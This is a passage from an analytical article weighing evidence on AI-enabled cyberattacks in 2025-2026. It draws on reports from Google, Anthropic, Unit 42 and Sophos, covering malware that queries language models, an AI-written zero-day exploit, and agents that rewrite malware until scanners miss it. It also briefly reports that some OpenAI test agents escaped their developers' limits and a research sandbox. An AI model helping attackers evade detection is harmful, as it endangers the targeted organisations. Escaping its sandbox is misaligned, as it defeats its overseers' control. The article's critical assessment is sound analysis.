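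The doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues had uploaded the file themselves during final testing. As Raz said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, the idea that it was "in the wild" had helped the news spread. ESET corrected its account but maintained that this was the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible as a description of the code, although nobody had used it in an attack.

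The team's paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), reports that the prototype could go from searching a computer to writing a tailored ransom note without human help, using a model that anyone can download. However, the tests took place under controlled conditions, and the prototype could not spread through a network, survive on a machine long term or use advanced methods to avoid detection, which are abilities that real ransomware attacks depend on heavily.

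Google's table identified PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept but did not mention NYU, and listed it under a heading about threat actors developing new capabilities. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* then presented Google's findings as confirmation that attackers were building similar malware, although one of the five examples behind those findings was NYU's own PROMPTLOCK.

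### How well the malware worked

Google was fairly frank about the limits of its findings, calling the use of AI by running malware "nascent" and reporting that PROMPTFLUX, in its current state, could not compromise a victim's device or network. Its developer had disabled the function that would have let it replace its own code. Yet Google opened the report with the claim likely to make news, announcing "a new operational phase of AI abuse".

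Most of the other activity in the report was still people asking Gemini for help. One Iranian group asked about a script that contained its server's address and encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. In several of these cases, Google wrote that it saw productivity gains, not new capabilities. Productivity was again the theme of its February update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

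The critics O'Flaherty (2025) interviewed in *AI Autopsy* were harsher. Tony Gee, a security consultant, cited the researcher Marcus Hutchins's argument that PROMPTFLUX simply prompts Gemini for ways to evade antivirus software, which Gemini cannot provide. David Sancho of the security firm Trend Micro pointed out that such malware fails if it loses access to its model, and that an unexpected connection to Gemini could reveal it. Google had already disabled PROMPTFLUX's access, but that would not work on QUIETVAULT, which uses whatever AI tools it finds on the victim's computer.

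Detection rates were less reassuring than some critics suggested. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 called PROMPTLOCK easy to detect because more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal recognized it, but many still did not, months after the publicity. More than half recognized QUIETVAULT. The headline of Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) overstated the case. Google had seen three of the five in real operations, and its point was that malware was using AI, not that AI had written it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, gave O'Flaherty a more measured description, "a step forward from hypothetical".

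A later report supports the view that such malware was rare. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI, including ordinary malware that merely used an AI brand. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company says its products blocked them all. The 12 are distinct files, and one of them, a fake recipe app, had reached more than 50 organizations. The customer data ends in June 2025, before CERT-UA's investigation and ESET's announcement.

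## AI-run attacks in 2026

The malware that Google described in November 2025 used AI mostly for things ordinary malware could already do. Google's next major finding, on May 11, 2026, was more serious. Its Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had working code to exploit a zero-day software flaw, and that it believed they had developed the code with AI. This was the first such case Google had identified.

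### The criminals' zero-day

The criminals, whom Google called prominent but did not name, had teamed up to plan a mass attack. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, on a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computer systems. To use it, an attacker already needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the tool's developer and wrote that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use". Google reported no victims but did not rule them out.

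Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model, though it did not see anyone ask a model for the exploit and doesn't think they used Gemini. It based this on the script's tutorial-style comments, tidy textbook layout and severity score, which a model had apparently made up. These are good reasons to think that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence for Google's further claim that AI helped find the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google pointed out that the flaw was a logic error, an exception the developer had written into the login check, and that LLMs are better than traditional scanners at finding such errors. AI could plausibly have helped find the flaw, but human reviewers find logic errors too.

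Better evidence came in September, when Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to look for flaws around the clock. Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude instead of guessing from the style of the code. One automated workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in one month. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab.

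Google's May report also described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. This makes it more flexible than PROMPTSTEAL, which sent its model fixed requests. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store. A suspected Chinese group had also used AI agents, with little human oversight, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google did not report whether the agents got into either. Attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

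### 832 banned accounts

Three weeks later Anthropic published the largest set of cases so far. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The investigators chose the accounts they knew enough about to match the users' activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalog of hacking methods.

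Writing malware was the most common use. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The investigators gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

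Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this large rise. They also list growth in the number of attackers using AI as a key finding, citing the same percentage, but a rising share of risky accounts in a hand-picked sample does not show that there are more attackers.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of its full study, makes a stronger claim than the study does. It describes a shift from breaking into networks toward working inside them, citing an 8.9% rise in the use of AI to find accounts on a compromised network and an 8.6% fall in phishing. In the full study, Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift" and report that the most common techniques hardly changed.

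In Anthropic's study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good guide to who is dangerous. The group behind the November 2025 espionage case got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. It stood out because it had built a system that let Claude carry out one step after another. Anthropic infers that AI now does difficult work for people who couldn't do it themselves. This is plausible, but the study has no comparable group of attackers from before AI.

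These figures can't show what share of all attacks use AI, because Anthropic found everyone in the sample through their use of Claude. Estimating that share would require collecting attacks regardless of whether they involved AI, then counting those that did. Mishcon de Reya suggested that wider data support Anthropic's trend, citing Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon's figure covers a broader set of breaches, but attackers can exploit software flaws with or without AI.

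### Las Vegas in August

Concern about AI agents grew over the summer. In July, *JadePuffer*, an episode of the podcast Smashing Security, discussed what it called the first documented fully autonomous ransomware attack by an AI agent. In August, Lyons spent a week at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in Las Vegas, then talked about them with host Brandon Vigliarolo on The Kettle, her publication's podcast.

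According to the description of The Register's August 16 episode, *Black Hat and DEF CON are AI conferences now, too*, Lyons had written that week that practically all her discussions at the conferences centered on AI and its potential effects on critical infrastructure. She also reported that several current and former government leaders were worried about recent events. The description doesn't include her view on whether they were right.

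The Register also ran a piece under the same title, which SC Media UK's *AI agents and cybersecurity threats dominate discussions at Black Hat* summarized without naming Lyons. Much of the alarm was about agents that had escaped their developers' limits, including some of OpenAI's internal models. Those were failures of control at an AI company, not misuse by criminals. People at the conferences feared that attackers would use such agents against water systems, which often rely on old technology and default passwords. Recent attacks on water systems had no direct link to AI, but the consensus was that AI could make these systems much easier to scout and exploit.

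*How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference* (Geller, 2026) gives a similar impression of Black Hat. That two reporters heard the same thing is good evidence of what the industry was worried about that summer, but little evidence of how many attacks AI was running.

### Russian spies and ShinyHunters

Anthropic's September report had more direct evidence. It covered activity between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation that the company, in line with public reporting, linked to Midnight Blizzard. The hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from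 a North African government technology authority.

AI probably helped the group most by keeping its malware usable. When security companies learn to detect a spy's tools, the spy normally has to rebuild them, which takes time and money. Here, AI agents checked whether security products flagged the malware and rewrote it until none did. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden back to defenders, though it wrote that attackers could now outpace new detections "at least in theory". A person still made each targeting decision. Part of this account has outside support, since Microsoft had published a report in July on the method the group used to reach victims through hotel Wi-Fi.

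The criminal case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the crew that had given Lyons its account of the 2025 theft of Salesforce customers' data. They usually got in with stolen credentials. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents then did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers' systems in about 34 hours.

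The affiliates also stole victims' keys to AI services and used them to run further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing and appeared to be responsible for the activity. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies being extorted.

Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, and the case's figures for speed and scale are impressive. For example, one affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so these figures alone don't show how much AI added.

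According to the report, none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. More autonomy did not necessarily mean more damage. Of the three things "new" could mean in 2025, the September cases again best support familiar attacks with less human work. They are also better evidence than before that small groups can work at this scale, although some of those groups were clearly skilled.

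### Google's change of tone

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still writing about "productivity gains" for attackers, but it titled its September 8 report *From Prompting to Autonomy*. According to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), the report's main finding was that criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly used AI to automate and scale up their attacks. The headline's claim about reach is more plausible than a claim of equal ability would be, because AI agents let a small crew try many more targets but don't give it an intelligence service's spies, money and time.

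At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. These frameworks are sets of AI agents designed for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously. The group wrote in the report's title that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

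Google also had a commercial interest, since its post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the November findings and advertised a Gemini-based security product. Its conclusion still deserves some weight because it matches Anthropic's, and the two companies monitor different models. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients and helped produce the ARTEX guidance, so it can learn about attacks that didn't involve Gemini.

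### What Sophos found on its customers' computers

The security company Sophos, which monitors customers' systems and responds to attacks, had very different findings. Its *Fake AI, real malware* reviews the cases it handled between July 2, 2025 and June 29, 2026. Staff had tagged 86 of these as involving AI, but the review confirmed only 34. In 25 of the others, harmless AI tools for programmers had set off an alarm, and in the remaining 27 an AI-related word had merely appeared in the case.

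Sophos then added four cases that its analysts had found in other ways, bringing the total to 38. In 30 of them, the "AI" was fake software used as bait. Someone would search for an AI coding tool, click on a malicious ad, and land on a convincing installation page with commands to copy and run. The commands installed malware. Attackers used Claude's name in 26 of the cases. Sophos wrote in its summary that nearly all of the 34 cases that had held up on review involved fake AI sites or software.

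Attackers seemed to use AI as a tool in only three cases, and a person was in charge each time. In one, an attacker used the coding assistant Cursor to develop and test ways of avoiding detection. The second was a ransomware attack with suspiciously tidy, heavily commented scripts. The ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand. Sophos considers the evidence of AI in that attack circumstantial.

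The third case was much clearer. An attacker had built a remote-control program with Claude and left the source code in a public repository, where the change history listed a "claude" account alongside the human developer. The attacker had entered through a device that Sophos was not monitoring, but Sophos's software flagged the program as soon as it reached a monitored device.

Sophos could not confirm any case of malware calling a model while running, or of an agent running an attack with minimal human involvement. It did not conclude that such attacks were impossible, citing reports that OpenAI's test agents had escaped a research sandbox and reached Hugging Face's live systems. It warned that attackers would probably catch up with what models can do.

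### Why both pictures can be true

Anthropic can see what a user asks Claude to do, but often not the result. It can ban an account for requesting malware without ever learning whether the malware reached anyone. Sophos sees what arrives on a customer's computer, such as a file, a command or a login with a stolen password, but a stolen password looks the same whether a person or an AI agent found it. Fake AI software is much easier to count than AI-run attacks because the attacker puts the name "Claude" on it.

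Sophos's analysts added four cases by hand, including all three in which attackers seemed to use AI as a tool. The original 86 tags had caught none of them. If attackers used AI in 300 of a security company's 1,000 cases but left recognizable signs of it in only 1% of those, the company would confirm three. Sophos's three cases are therefore a minimum, and AI use could be either rare or common among the people who attack its customers.

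The two companies also looked at different victims and different months. The Russian group targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, who may be very different from typical Sophos customers. Sophos stopped counting at the end of June, four months before Google and Mandiant published their advice on ARTEX, and noted that a few months is a long time in this field. Anthropic deliberately chose its most notable cases. Based on the evidence up to June, a business could reasonably worry more about the fake installers than about the Russian agents.

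Attackers sometimes accidentally reveal to investigators how they used AI models. On Beers with Talos, a podcast from Cisco's security research group, Arnaud Zobec and his colleagues discussed prompt logs and agent settings that attackers had left behind. Such files let a responder read what an attacker asked a model to do, even if the model ran on the attacker's own machine and no AI company was monitoring it.
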